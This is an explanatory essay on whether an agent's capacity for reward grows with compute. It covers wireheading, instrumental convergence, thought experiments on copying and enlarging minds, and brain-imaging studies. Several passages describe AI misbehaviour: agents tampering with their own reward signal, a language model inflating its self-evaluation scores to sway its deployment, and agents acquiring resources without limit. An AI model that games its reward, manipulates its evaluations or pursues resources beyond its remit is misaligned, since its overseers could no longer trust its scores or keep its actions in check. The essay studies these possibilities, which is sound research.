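# Whether an agent's capacity for reward grows with compute, and what that means for resource acquisition

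## What it would mean for reward to grow with compute

In artificial intelligence, reward is a number that a learning program receives as feedback on what it has done. In psychology and ordinary speech, the word also covers the things people work for and the pleasure those things bring. Compute is the processing and memory available to an agent, whether in neurons or in chips. Writers on advanced AI and on the welfare of possible digital minds have asked whether more compute would let an agent have more reward. If it would, and the gain has no limit, an agent that wants reward would always have a use for more hardware and the matter and energy it requires.

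Suppose an agent that runs on one computer gains a second of the same kind. It could use the extra memory to store a bigger reward number. It could run twice as fast, start a copy of itself, or keep the new machine as a backup. It might join the two machines into one larger mind that feels more. Or it could plan better and get more of what it already wanted in the outside world. Whether any of this gives the agent more reward depends on what "reward" means, and people conflate at least three meanings.

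### Signal, utility and pleasure

A reward signal is the number a learning agent receives as feedback. Training makes the actions that preceded a high number more likely, and the agent may come to seek the number itself. A utility function ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, by how much an agent prefers them, and it need not involve any feeling. Felt pleasure involves valence (how good or bad an experience feels) and hedonic intensity (how strongly it feels that way at a given moment).

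The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a chess-playing robot with an internal register that records its wins. If the robot's utility function rewards making the register as large as possible, a small routine that keeps adding one to it increases the robot's utility more than playing chess does, but that routine is worthless if the utility function is about games won in the world. The register could go from ten to a billion without the robot winning another game or feeling any pleasure.

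Adding to the register is a case of wireheading, which means raising one's own reward signal or pleasure directly instead of bringing about what it normally tracks. The name comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes how a rat in that experiment pushed a bar, which sent current through a wire to the reward center of its brain. Some rats in such experiments kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst, according to the educational site AISafety.info.

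The value of the second computer to the chess robot depends on whether reward means the signal, games won, or pleasure. A register of $n$ bits can count up to $2^n - 1$, so going from 64 bits to 128 raises the largest possible signal from about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ with very little extra hardware. The robot would probably win modestly more games, because it could search more moves ahead. It would gain no pleasure unless it can feel.

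People show a similar split, though the comparison with the robot is loose. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that the brain chemical dopamine drives "wanting" a reward and does not produce the pleasure of having it. They describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users reported that both buttons were worthless but still pressed the cocaine button more. Addicted people also often feel intense urges to take a drug while sincerely wishing to quit, so a person's urges, considered preferences and pleasure can all diverge. An upgrade that strengthened only the urges would make an agent work harder for reward without making it any happier, so increased reward-seeking is weak evidence that an agent feels more.

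The reward signal and the utility function do coincide under some conditions, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which. They start from the four standard axioms of rational preference, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The agent can compare any two prospects (completeness), its preferences do not go in circles (transitivity), mixing the same third prospect into two options does not change which it prefers (independence), and some gamble between a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good to it as one in the middle (continuity). An agent that satisfies these acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function $u$. To turn that into a sum of rewards, each depending only on the latest experience, takes a fifth axiom about how much a preference shrinks when an extra step comes before it. With all five,

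$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t$ is the next step of experience, $h$ is everything after it, $r$ is the reward for that step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount on what follows.

The same theorems fix $u$ only up to a positive multiple and an added constant, and $r$ only up to a positive multiple. Multiplying every reward by a thousand therefore leaves the agent's choices unchanged. So a bigger number does not by itself mean more of anything the agent prefers, and one agent's utility of 50 can't be compared with another's utility of 5. However, neither rescaling a utility function nor adding a constant changes whether it has a finite maximum.

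### What the extra hardware could buy

For pleasure, and for a signal that simply adds up over time, a piece of accounting helps:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{number of minds} \times \text{subjective time per mind} \times \text{average intensity}.$$

Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it, so by definition it equals calendar time multiplied by running speed. Utility in general has no equivalent equation, because a utility function can rank whole histories in ways that can't be expressed as a sum over moments.

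Suppose the agent on its one computer would live ten subjective years at an average intensity of 3 on some scale, for a total of 30. Running at double speed for the same calendar period would raise the total to 60. So would living twice as long, doubling the intensity, or starting a copy that lives the same ten years. But if the agent cares only about its own pleasure, it has less reason to start a copy, because the extra 30 goes to a new mind, unless the agent counts its copies as itself. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy would be a new person or a further instance of the old one. For an agent with goals in the outside world, the issue may not arise. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) notes that copies might together create more utility than a single system, depending on exactly how the agent's goals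 are specified.

Using compute to divide reward into finer steps mostly doesn't increase the reward, though it can look as if it does. A signal that runs from 0 to 1 in 65,536 steps has the same maximum as one with 256 steps. The extra steps let an agent tell a good outcome from a slightly better one, which may help it learn or choose, but they don't themselves add to the total reward.

Running faster is the most straightforward way for one agent to gain, if subjective time is what counts. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, with enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. They expect speed to rise roughly in proportion to spending until it nears the limits of the technology. The philosopher Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, disputes that subjective time is what counts. On one plausible theory, time seems to slow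 down when a person's thoughts run fast relative to events outside, and Mogensen sees no reason why that ratio alone should make a pain worse. If clock time is the right measure, doubling the speed leaves the total at 30.

The effect of hardware is least certain for the remaining term, average intensity. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds might reach levels of bliss that human brains cannot, but most of their case is about design. Human pleasure is limited for evolutionary reasons that an engineer could ignore. That gives no particular reason to think the better design needs a bigger computer. A footnote addresses size more directly, saying that even if some pleasure is so absorbing that nothing could be more intense, a larger mind that is "more conscious" might contain a greater amount of it. On that view, "intensity" in the equation has to mean the amount of good feeling at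 a moment, not just its peak strength.

How fast might that amount grow? *On Moral Scaling Laws*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through the candidates for a closely related quantity, the moral weight of a mind, without endorsing any:

- If size makes no difference, joining the second computer to the first adds nothing.
- If feeling comes from many small parts acting independently, doubling the parts doubles it.
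- If it comes from interactions between different kinds of parts, doubling everything could multiply it by four or more.
- If extra parts interfere with one another, or produce duplicates that don't count again, the gain is less than double.
- If every subsystem that would be a mind on its own still counts as one inside a larger brain, the total grows exponentially. (This really multiplies the number of minds, so it is not obvious that the agent which made the purchase gets the benefit.)

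A little algebra shows how much depends on the choice. Say the available hardware does $C$ operations per second, a mind of a given size needs $c$ operations for each subjective second, and it has an amount of feeling $i(c)$ at each moment. The hardware can then support $C/c$ subjective seconds per clock second, whether in one fast mind or many slow ones, and the total reward per clock second is

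$$\frac{C}{c}\, i(c).$$

If we ignore limits on speed and the overhead of memory and communication, doubling $C$ doubles this total whatever the scaling law, as long as the minds have some positive feeling to begin with. So if computers can feel at all, the claim that more compute allows more pleasure *in the world* is fairly easy to defend, and much easier than the claim that it allows more pleasure for *one agent*, which requires either that subjective time counts or that $i(c)$ keeps rising.

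### The argument for endless acquisition

The full argument runs as follows.

1. An agent's capacity for reward, the most it can have per unit of time, grows with its compute.
2. The agent wants that reward, in the sense that it chooses actions because they bring more of it.
3. The agent never reaches a ceiling beyond which more compute adds nothing.
4. Each addition of compute brings the agent more than it costs to acquire.
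5. So the agent keeps acquiring compute, and the matter and energy that compute requires.

The argument requires "reward" to mean the same thing throughout. Suppose brain research showed that larger minds can feel more pleasure, and AI experiments showed that trained systems try to raise their reward numbers. Together, these findings would not support the argument, because the AI systems might feel nothing and the larger minds might not care about any number.

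The conclusion resembles a better-known one, instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007; in print 2008) described such "drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and stated it more carefully, as the claim that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In that thesis compute is a tool, as when the chess robot breaks into other machines to play better chess. In the argument about reward, compute is also where the reward happens, so an agent with no project left in the outside world could still want a larger machine to enjoy itself on. Bostrom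 considered whether a superintelligence without rivals might stop at the computers it needs to run its mind and some virtual reality, and answered that it could use more to run faster, last longer or create additional lives.

The evidence on whether an agent's capacity for reward grows with compute depends on what "reward" means. If reward is a stored number, calculating how large a number the agent's memory can hold is almost enough to answer the question. If reward is pleasure, the evidence has to come indirectly from thought experiments about enlarging and copying minds, studies of human brains, and comparisons between species.

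Whether the agent wants the reward is a separate question, and both formal models and the behavior of trained AI systems bear on it. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. On this view, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines recognize and seek out trash, producing an agent that cares about trash. However, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models? (2025)* points out that a system that can affect its own scores can raise them either by doing the task better or by manipulating the measurement. Manipulation would not by itself show what the system wants, because, as the same paper warns, a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades as a means to something else, such as influencing whether its developers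 deploy it.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports an experiment that gives another reason for caution. Agents trained with a standard learning algorithm had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, they received reward for relieving three artificial needs, and some had a button that reset the needs at once. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. The best strategy available to agents with the button was to press it once or twice and then finish the task. Instead, they tampered with their reward and got less of it than they could have, and their choices stayed close to random, so it is hard to describe them as wanting as much reward as possible.

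A utilitarian may want resources to go to a super-beneficiary, a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into its own well-being. Others could therefore have a reason to give such a being more compute, even if it never asked for any.

The premise about ceilings depends on the shape of the agent's utility function and on physics. An agent's utility can be bounded, meaning it never exceeds some finite value, without the agent being satiable, meaning it gains nothing more once it has some finite amount of resources. For example, if utility from $x$ units of compute is $x/(1+x)$, it never exceeds 1, but every extra unit still adds a little. An agent whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist, an example from Shulman and Bostrom, already has everything it wants and, if it is certain about the stars, has no use for the second computer. But Bostrom points out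 that an uncertain agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had really made 32. Metoyer's needs have a hard cap. Relieving them can never yield more than 0.75 per episode, because the agent cannot relieve more need than it started with. More hardware would not raise that figure, so the cap removes the reason to expand for the sake of this reward, but it did not stop the tampering.

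Arguments for acquiring resources most often move too quickly past the downsides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* shows that the best result an agent can expect cannot get worse if new resources only add options and every old option stays available on the same terms. But real acquisition takes time, changes the environment and may provoke others to respond. Even the assumption that money, energy or compute helps with any end involves "quite a bit of idealization", according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)*. Bostrom replies that acquisition could come to require very little. Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, it can obtain a large part of the observable universe with roughly the resources needed for the first launch, and then even steeply shrinking benefits might justify going on. But Bostrom limits this to agents that have the technology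 and face no rivals of similar power. An agent that has such rivals, or that cannot yet turn raw matter into useful machines efficiently, may often find further expansion not worthwhile.

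## Thought experiments on copying, enlarging and speeding up a mind

Nobody can yet attach a second computer to a machine that feels pleasure and measure what changes, so philosophers have imagined copying, splitting, joining or speeding up a mind's hardware and asked how much experience exists before and after. Their answers vary a lot, mostly depending on how the new hardware connects to the old.

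### Two brains in the same state

Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom, and both are in pain. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether there are two pains or only one, produced by both brains. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. This question is separate from personal identity, because someone could hold that one person has both pains, or that two people literally share a single pain.

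If Unification is true, an agent that uses its second computer to run an exact copy of itself, living through the same events, adds no pleasure to the world, let alone to its own life. Bostrom rejects Unification, mainly because of its implications.

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so concern about suffering gives no reason not to make it. Likewise, torturing a person would add no suffering if the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thought the data made quite likely, random physical processes almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, which Bostrom takes to be absurd.

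Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In a universe big enough to contain every possible observation, a few observers with faulty instruments read 3.1, but far more read 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. If identical experiences merge into one, each possible experience occurs only once. The two readings are then equally common, and neither is evidence of the true temperature.

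Unification would be strange even if its defenders found another way to block these consequences. It implies that whether your brain produces any experience at 10:32 tonight depends on whether some brain in a distant galaxy, perhaps millions of years ago, had already been in the same state.

The only explicit opinion on the question that Bostrom could find in print came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who favored Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical sensory input. A surgeon swaps small matching parts of the brains until all their matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you never jump across the table, but you end up on the far side, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where *you* are, and that two streams of experience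 exist throughout, whether we say the brains traded places or stayed put and exchanged their matter.

### Splitting a computer down the middle

If copying a mind adds experience, the new experience has to appear at some point during the copying. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a powerful enough computer running the right program would be conscious. He imagines a computer built of copper wires, running a mind together with a virtual world for it to live in, and turns it into two computers in four steps:

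1. Current flows along each wire as the program runs.
2. An engineer imagines a plane running lengthwise through each wire. As it happens, no current crosses the plane.
3. The engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, and does the same to every logic gate and memory register.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation, moves the two halves far apart, and adjusts the power supply so that each half has the current and voltage that the original had.

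The second mind must appear at step 3, when the insulation goes in, because imagining a plane changes nothing and step 4 only separates two systems that already work independently. Before step 3, if the top half of a wire were blocked, current would flow around the blockage through the bottom half. With the insulation in place, it wouldn't, and the two halves would compute different things if they received different inputs.

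Bostrom then considers a machine in which every logic gate is replaced by two gates side by side, whose outputs join before reaching the next pair. The doubled machine can't run a more complex program, and disconnecting one gate of a pair doesn't change the computation. Only single operations happen twice, such as one negation or the reading of one bit, and these are far too simple to be conscious. So the machine still has one mind, with no more experience than before. For any experience to exist twice, the two rows of gates have to stay separate across enough circuitry, and for long enough, for each row to produce some experience on its own. Only that part of the experience is then duplicated.

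An agent that uses its second computer as a gate-by-gate backup for the first therefore becomes more robust but gets no extra pleasure. If it instead runs an independent copy of itself on the second computer, it doubles the pleasure in the world, though not necessarily its own. Two machines with the same parts, running the same program, can differ by a factor of two in how much pleasure they produce per unit of compute.

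People who start from a different intuition draw the opposite conclusion from the same wires. *Is brain size morally relevant*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, lays out the reasoning. Inserting a sheet where no current was going to cross seems too small a change to double the experience. If the total stays the same, each half must have half the original's experience, so the original was worth more than either half because it was bigger. The essay cites Almond, who held that a mind has more value the more redundant its hardware is. It leans toward Bostrom's side, though, on the grounds that the thickness of a wire matters little or not at all. The proportional view seems to require that experience obey something like the conservation of energy, and Reducing Suffering objects elsewhere that consciousness has no such law.

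Bostrom's answer is also hard to accept for anyone who thinks that only actual events can affect experience. It makes the amount of experience depend on what the current *would* have done if something had blocked a wire, even though inserting the sheet doesn't change how the current flows. But anyone who rejects the answer for this reason has to explain why one computer with thick wires isn't already two computers with thin ones, or a thousand with very thin ones.

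### Unreliable parts and fractions of a mind

An AND gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose that a gate, by its physical nature, has a 99 percent chance of giving the right output each time, and that every other part of the computer is equally unreliable. Long computations will nearly always go wrong, since even a run of 1,000 operations has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting every output right. But occasionally a run will succeed by luck, and the machine will pass through exactly the same states as a reliable computer running a conscious mind. The question is whether the lucky run also produces that mind's experience.

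Bostrom first considers an easier version, in which each part is a reliable mechanism that a random device sometimes disables. If the devices disable nothing, the program runs normally. If they disable some parts and the random outputs happen to match the correct ones, the machine only mimics the program by coincidence.

We can't draw this distinction when the randomness is built into the parts themselves. We can imagine a continuous series of such machines, from perfectly reliable to pure noise, with the full experience at one end and none at the other. Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny drop in reliability somewhere in the middle would end the whole experience. The experience also couldn't disappear one fragment at a time, because all the parts are equally unreliable and no fragment is affected more than another. Bostrom concludes that the *quantity* of experience falls smoothly,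 so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. That number is only an illustration, and no formula links it to the reliability of the parts. Bostrom also considers that it may be indeterminate whether such a machine runs the program, and suggests that we could then adopt fractions of a mind as a more precise replacement for our ordinary concept.

The figure in "0.85 of a mind" measures how much experience there is, not how strongly it is felt. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, the pain hurts exactly as much as before, but there is less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a certain headache than when two people do. A change in hedonic intensity, by contrast, would change how the pain feels.

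An agent that wants more pleasure can use more reliable components to raise the quantity of experience from a single run of its program, but only up to 1. Going above 1 takes additional independent machines. The agent could never feel the improvement from better hardware, so trial and error would not teach it to prefer that hardware for the sake of pleasure. It would have to accept a philosophical theory about quantities of experience and then care about the quantity.

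### Joining a hundred brains

Carl Shulman instead imagined connecting separate conscious brains into one collective mind. He guessed that it would have at least roughly as much consciousness and moral weight as the separate minds had together. This guess is appealing because connecting the brains doesn't seem to take anything away from them.

But Bostrom's thought experiment about wires shows one way that joining computers could reduce the quantity of experience. He imagines pressing together 100 identical computers running in step and removing the insulation between them. This leaves one computer with very thick wires, and on his account the quantity of experience falls from 100 to 1. So Shulman's guess probably isn't right for every way of joining minds. It is more plausible if each brain keeps doing different work and the connections let the brains share results.

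Michael St. Jules, who writes about animal welfare, asked what happens if the enlarged system has to behave as the original did. In his example, a person has $N$ copies of the same brain, all receiving the same signals from the body and driving the same muscles. If the brains don't merge and feeling adds up across them, there is $N$ times as much feeling. The muscles also receive $N$ times the signal, so the person overreacts to everything. Evolution or an engineer could correct this by making each brain feel less in response to a given event, or by making the muscles respond less to a given amount of feeling.

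Say each brain's feeling is $e$ times the original and the response per unit of feeling is $r$ times the original. Behavior is back to normal when

$$N \times e \times r = 1,$$

and the total amount of feeling is $N \times e$. For $N = 100$, if the whole correction falls on feeling, then $e = 1/100$ and the total is 1, the same as for the single brain. If it all falls on the response, $e$ stays at 1 and the total is 100. St. Jules suggested splitting the correction evenly, so that $e$ and $r$ are both $1/10$ and the total is 10. In general the range runs from 1 to $N$, with $\sqrt{N}$ as the guess in the middle.

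Little supports the square root beyond the symmetry, which St. Jules called very speculative. The result also depends on how we divide up a brain. If there are three stages (sensing an injury, minding it, and acting on it) and each weakens by the same factor, the total amount of minding is $N^{1/3}$, or about 4.6 for 100 brains. The range alone doesn't help much, because it includes both the view that size makes no difference and the view that feeling is proportional to size. A simpler fix is for the person to keep one brain for the old job and use the other 99 for something else, such as sharper vision or a better memory, which might not involve any pleasure or pain. St. Jules thought this was a good reply to the whole argument.

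The researcher Jason Schukraft, whose report *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* prompted this exchange, was not persuaded by such cases. He argued that large brains consist of highly specialized parts, so they aren't collections of small brains. He added that human consciousness is unified, and that even if a piece of brain could be conscious on its own, that wouldn't make it conscious while it is part of a whole. He had also found no neuroscience papers suggesting that the number of neurons controls how intense a pleasure or pain is. But he also concluded in the report that no good objective measure of that intensity exists yet, so a real relationship could easily have gone undetected.

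The point about specialization seems to weaken the case for proportional growth. Reducing Suffering's essay on brain size describes a rat whose brain contains subroutines equivalent to 1,000 insect brains. When the rat hurts itself, its high-level systems suffer, but many of the subroutines keep passing information along. The essay then imagines a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any given time and 200,000 suffer after a punch in the face. The punch adds 100,000 suffering parts, a tenth of what a million insects would add if each were injured separately. The essay treats this as growth with the 5/6 power of size. But if the same percentages held in a brain ten times larger, the punch would add ten times as much suffering, so growth would still be proportional. The example therefore gives a reason to count a large brain for less than the sum of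 its parts, but not a reason to choose any particular exponent.

Schukraft also expected that two yoked brains would be two separate seats of consciousness. If so, an agent that wants pleasure for itself would lose by joining brains. With 100 brains and the even split, the whole system contains ten times as much feeling as the original brain had alone, but the original brain now feels only a tenth as much.

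Behavior can't show how strongly each brain feels, because the equation holds behavior fixed across the entire range. The essay on brain size describes a similar problem. Harry, a human, barely notices 50 pain signals from his knee because 500 pleasant signals compete with them. Sam, a snail with only 5 pleasant signals, recoils from a shock that produces the same 50 pain signals. This suggests that the strength of a feeling is relative to the mind's other activity. Shulman objected that if all of Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, Harry could make mostly the same choices but would remember his earlier feelings as stronger and richer. The essay answers that Sam would report the same thing after the same change. At most, memory allows a mind's present feelings to be compared with its past ones, but it doesn't provide a common scale for Harry and Sam.

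### Split brains and larger minds

Surgeons have done something like the reverse of joining brains. To stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading, they cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. The patients seem much the same in everyday life. In the laboratory, researchers can show a patient the word TAXABLE so that TAX reaches only the left half of the brain and ABLE only the right. When asked what the word is, the patient says "TAX", while the left hand, which the right half controls, writes ABLE.

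Schukraft took this as real evidence for two centers of consciousness and thought it plausible to give such a patient twice the moral weight. *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, brainstorming notes written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also mentions double weight as a view one might accept. The patient is still a single subject on other plausible readings of the evidence. Bostrom doesn't treat these patients as a case of Duplication, because the reason for suspecting two minds is that the halves seem to have *different* experiences.

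Two minds don't necessarily have twice as much feeling as one. The essay *Experience size* describes a disagreement about this with Bob Fischer, who led a project at the research group Rethink Priorities comparing the welfare of different species. Both sides accept that split-brain surgery creates two streams of experience, each feeling one side of the body. They disagree about how much the patient suffers in total when both arms are in an ice bath. Fischer holds that each stream can suffer about 0.99 times as much as the original person, since nearly every kind of feeling survives in each half, so the total is about 1.98 times as bad as for someone with an intact brain. *Experience size* holds that each stream is about half as big as the original, so the total is about 0.99 times as bad.

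If Fischer is right, cutting a machine down the middle can nearly double the total capacity for pleasure without adding any hardware, at least until the pieces become too small to support a mind. Compute would then be a poor guide to how much pleasure a system could have. If *Experience size* is right, dividing a mind changes the amount of feeling little, and that amount depends more closely on the amount of hardware.

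The essay uses the "size" of an experience to mean how much there is in it at one moment, as distinct from how intense it is. Closing one eye gives a rough idea of having a smaller visual field. An ache in both arms is worse than an equally intense ache in one arm. The essay doesn't claim that it is twice as bad, and it might be only 1.5 times as bad.

This clarifies Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that a larger mind could contain more pleasure even when that pleasure is already as intense as possible, because the pleasure would fill a bigger field. A limit on intensity then wouldn't limit the amount of pleasure, and an agent that had reached maximum intensity might still gain from more hardware.

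For that to work, the hardware has to enlarge a part of the field that contributes to pleasure or pain. Doubling the gates, as in Bostrom's example, doesn't enlarge the field at all. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a lot of the human brain processes high-resolution vision, yet people with blurry sight, or none, seem just as aware as anyone else. On the view in *Experience size*, a blind person's field is smaller, but the missing part may have contributed little pleasure or pain. An agent could therefore use a lot of compute for richer perception and get hardly any more pleasure.

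It is also unclear whether extreme pleasures add up. According to the essay, mild aches in two arms barely affect each other, but severe ones might. Competition for attention should matter most for the kind of pleasure Shulman and Bostrom have in mind, which is so absorbing that it overrides every other concern. If attention is limited, a bigger field of bliss might only spread it more thinly. A designer could perhaps increase attention as well, but nobody knows how much compute that would take.

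The essay on brain size credits Robert Wiblin with a related argument, which compares a mouse with a "Mouse+" that has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and more, so it seems to deserve at least as much weight. But added circuits can suppress feelings as well as add to them, and a mind can gain abilities without gaining pleasure. The gains could also shrink as a brain gets larger. *On Moral Scaling Laws* notes that some of the extra interactions possible in a much larger brain surely never influence what a given part does. If only actual influence matters, adding parts contributes less than a count of possible interactions would suggest. The larger-mind suggestion is coherent, and it shows that a ceiling on intensity need not be a ceiling on pleasure, but there is little reason so far to think that pleasure keeps rising as a mind grows.

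### Running a thousand times faster

Speeding up a mind avoids most of these problems because it creates no second mind and requires no merging. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the gains can go to existing individuals who currently run slowly.

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed experiences about 42 days of subjective time in one clock hour. If an hour of mild contentment is worth 1 to a person, the same contentment in the faster mind is worth 1,000 per clock hour if value depends on subjective time, and 1 if it depends on clock time. *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* describes the subjective-time view as a common intuition, under which a minute of a hummingbird's pleasure is worth three minutes of ours if its consciousness runs three times as fast.

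Mogensen doubts this, and first separates how long an experience feels from how long a person believes it lasted. Six minutes of pain are no better for someone who believes they lasted only five. So if subjective time matters, something in the experience itself must make time feel longer, and Mogensen looks for something of this kind that would also make pain worse.

Many reports of accidents fit the idea that time feels slow when thoughts outpace outside events. A few seconds felt like about five minutes to one student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour. But even if racing thoughts alone can't make a pain worse, that only partly answers the argument about fast digital minds, because speeding up the computer speeds up the feelings along with the thoughts.

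A different theory, which fits the digital case better, holds that experience comes in discrete frames, like a film, and that time feels longer when there are more frames per second. Some experiments support the claim that experience is discrete. People looking at a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backward, as wheels do in films, which suggests that the visual system samples the scene at intervals. Mogensen then asks why the number of frames should matter. We can't just count frames as units of pain, because a mind with continuous experience might have no frames, and its pain would still be bad.

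More frames would matter if consciousness switched off between them. Suppose each moment of experience lasts $x$ milliseconds and each gap lasts $y$. Packing in extra moments can fill the gaps, but once they are full there is no more clock time to use, so the most that a pain or pleasure can increase is by a factor of

$$\frac{x+y}{x} = 1 + \frac{y}{x}.$$

If, for illustration, moments lasted 40 milliseconds and gaps lasted 10, the maximum factor would be 1.25. A factor of 1,000 would require gaps 999 times as long as the moments, so ordinary people would be conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. Nobody knows the real values, or whether there are gaps at all. On this account, the faster mind benefits because it spends more clock time conscious, so the account doesn't show that subjective time matters in itself.

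Mogensen thinks simulations provide the strongest support for the intuition for subjective time. Suppose tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her on computers, with some runs taking less than an hour and others taking decades. Each run performs the same computation, and each life seems to feel the same from the inside, so it is natural to conclude that each contains the same amount of pleasure.

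A principle like the one Reducing Suffering proposes would support this conclusion. It states that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell from the inside which of them you are. Mogensen replies that to say two lives of different lengths feel the same, we have to decide how to match the moments of one with those of the other. If we match them by the clock, the fast and slow Simones are having very different experiences at the same moment, but if we match them by subjective time, we have already assumed that the two lives feel the same.

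Two lives can seem to differ in value even if *some* matching of their moments makes them indistinguishable. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second, or the same pain for two. If we match each time $t$ in the shorter pain with $2t$ in the longer one, the mind can't tell the matched moments apart, yet the longer pain seems clearly worse. Mogensen responds to the point that the computation is the same by arguing that abstract models of computation leave out how long each step takes. Experience happens in time, so such models may omit something relevant.

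These replies weaken the argument from Simone, but measuring pleasure by clock time also has awkward results. If an 80-year life were run in one hour, its joys would count for about 1/700,000 as much as the same joys at normal speed. A mind running at half speed would need half as many operations per second and get as much pleasure per clock hour, so the same computer could support twice as many minds. An agent that wanted only its own pleasure could give up most of its hardware and run very slowly for as long as possible, which is nearly the opposite of acquiring resources endlessly.

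Mogensen gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor subjective time matters fundamentally, and that some deeper property of an experience determines how good or bad it is. He also admits that the intuition in favor of subjective time is hard to give up. A thousandfold gain therefore remains possible, but it depends on an assumption about time that nobody has explained. On any of these views, running a mind faster doesn't make its pleasure at a given moment any stronger. Whether a bigger or busier brain would feel stronger pleasure is partly an empirical question.

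## Studies of the human brain: size, activity and the strength of feeling

One way to test whether more hardware brings stronger feeling is to scan many adults and see whether those with more brain tissue give higher ratings of how happy they are or how much a hot probe hurts. Most researchers have made a narrower comparison, between ratings and the amount of gray matter (the tissue that holds most of the brain's nerve cell bodies) in particular regions.

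### Brain tissue and happiness

Sato, Kochiyama and colleagues scanned 51 healthy volunteers in Japan, mostly in their early twenties, and gave them a four-item happiness questionnaire (*The structural neural substrate of subjective happiness*, 2015). Happier volunteers had more gray matter in the right precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain that helps people think about themselves. The test statistic was 4.44 with 46 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55.

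That is probably far too high. It comes from the best-fitting point in a search across several regions, and in a sample of 51 the best-fitting point will usually overstate the real relationship. Sato and colleagues cite research in which people who were more satisfied with life had *less* gray matter in the left precuneus. A larger region also isn't necessarily more active. *Resting-state neural activity and connectivity associated with subjective happiness* reports that happier people had weaker spontaneous activity in the right precuneus at rest.

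A much larger study found very little. Jamshidi, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Wellbeing and brain structure*, used scans of 38,982 people aged 45 to 82 from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Their well-being score combined general happiness with satisfaction about family, friends, health and money. People whose score was one standard deviation higher had only 0.008 standard deviations more gray matter in total. The confidence interval implies a partial correlation of about 0.02. When the team also adjusted for education, ethnicity, deprivation, smoking, drinking and body mass, the figure fell to 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (Some of these factors could be part of how brain and well-being affect each other, so the adjustment may remove a little of a real effect.)

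The results for single regions were also tiny, at most about 0.03, and went in both directions. Happier people had a slightly larger nucleus accumbens and a slightly smaller left caudate, although both belong to the brain's reward circuit, and parts of their visual cortex were thinner. The volume of the right precuneus, where Sato's team found its effect, was not significantly related to happiness. Neither was hippocampal volume, which Van 't Ent, den Braber and colleagues (2017), in *Associations between subjective well-being and subcortical brain volumes*, had linked to well-being in 724 twins and siblings.

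This null result is only limited evidence about whether bigger brains feel more. Both Sato's and Jamshidi's teams removed the effect of head size from their data, so they tested whether people with more gray matter *for their head size* are happier, not whether people with bigger brains are. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of how intensely people feel pleasure and pain. A person with great joys and great miseries might give the same answers as someone who rarely feels anything strongly.

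### Brain tissue and pain

Pain is easier to study, because researchers can give everyone the same stimulus. In 2012 Erpelding and colleagues measured the temperatures at which heat and cold began to hurt 80 healthy young adults. The primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and temperature, was thicker in the more sensitive people, and the team described the correlation as strong. *Correlations between Brain Cortical Thickness and Cutaneous Pain Thresholds Are Atypical in Adults with Migraine* notes that they looked only at regions selected in advance, and reports a search of the whole cortex. Healthy people with lower pain thresholds again had thicker cortex, but in an area toward the side of the brain. People with migraine showed no such relationship.

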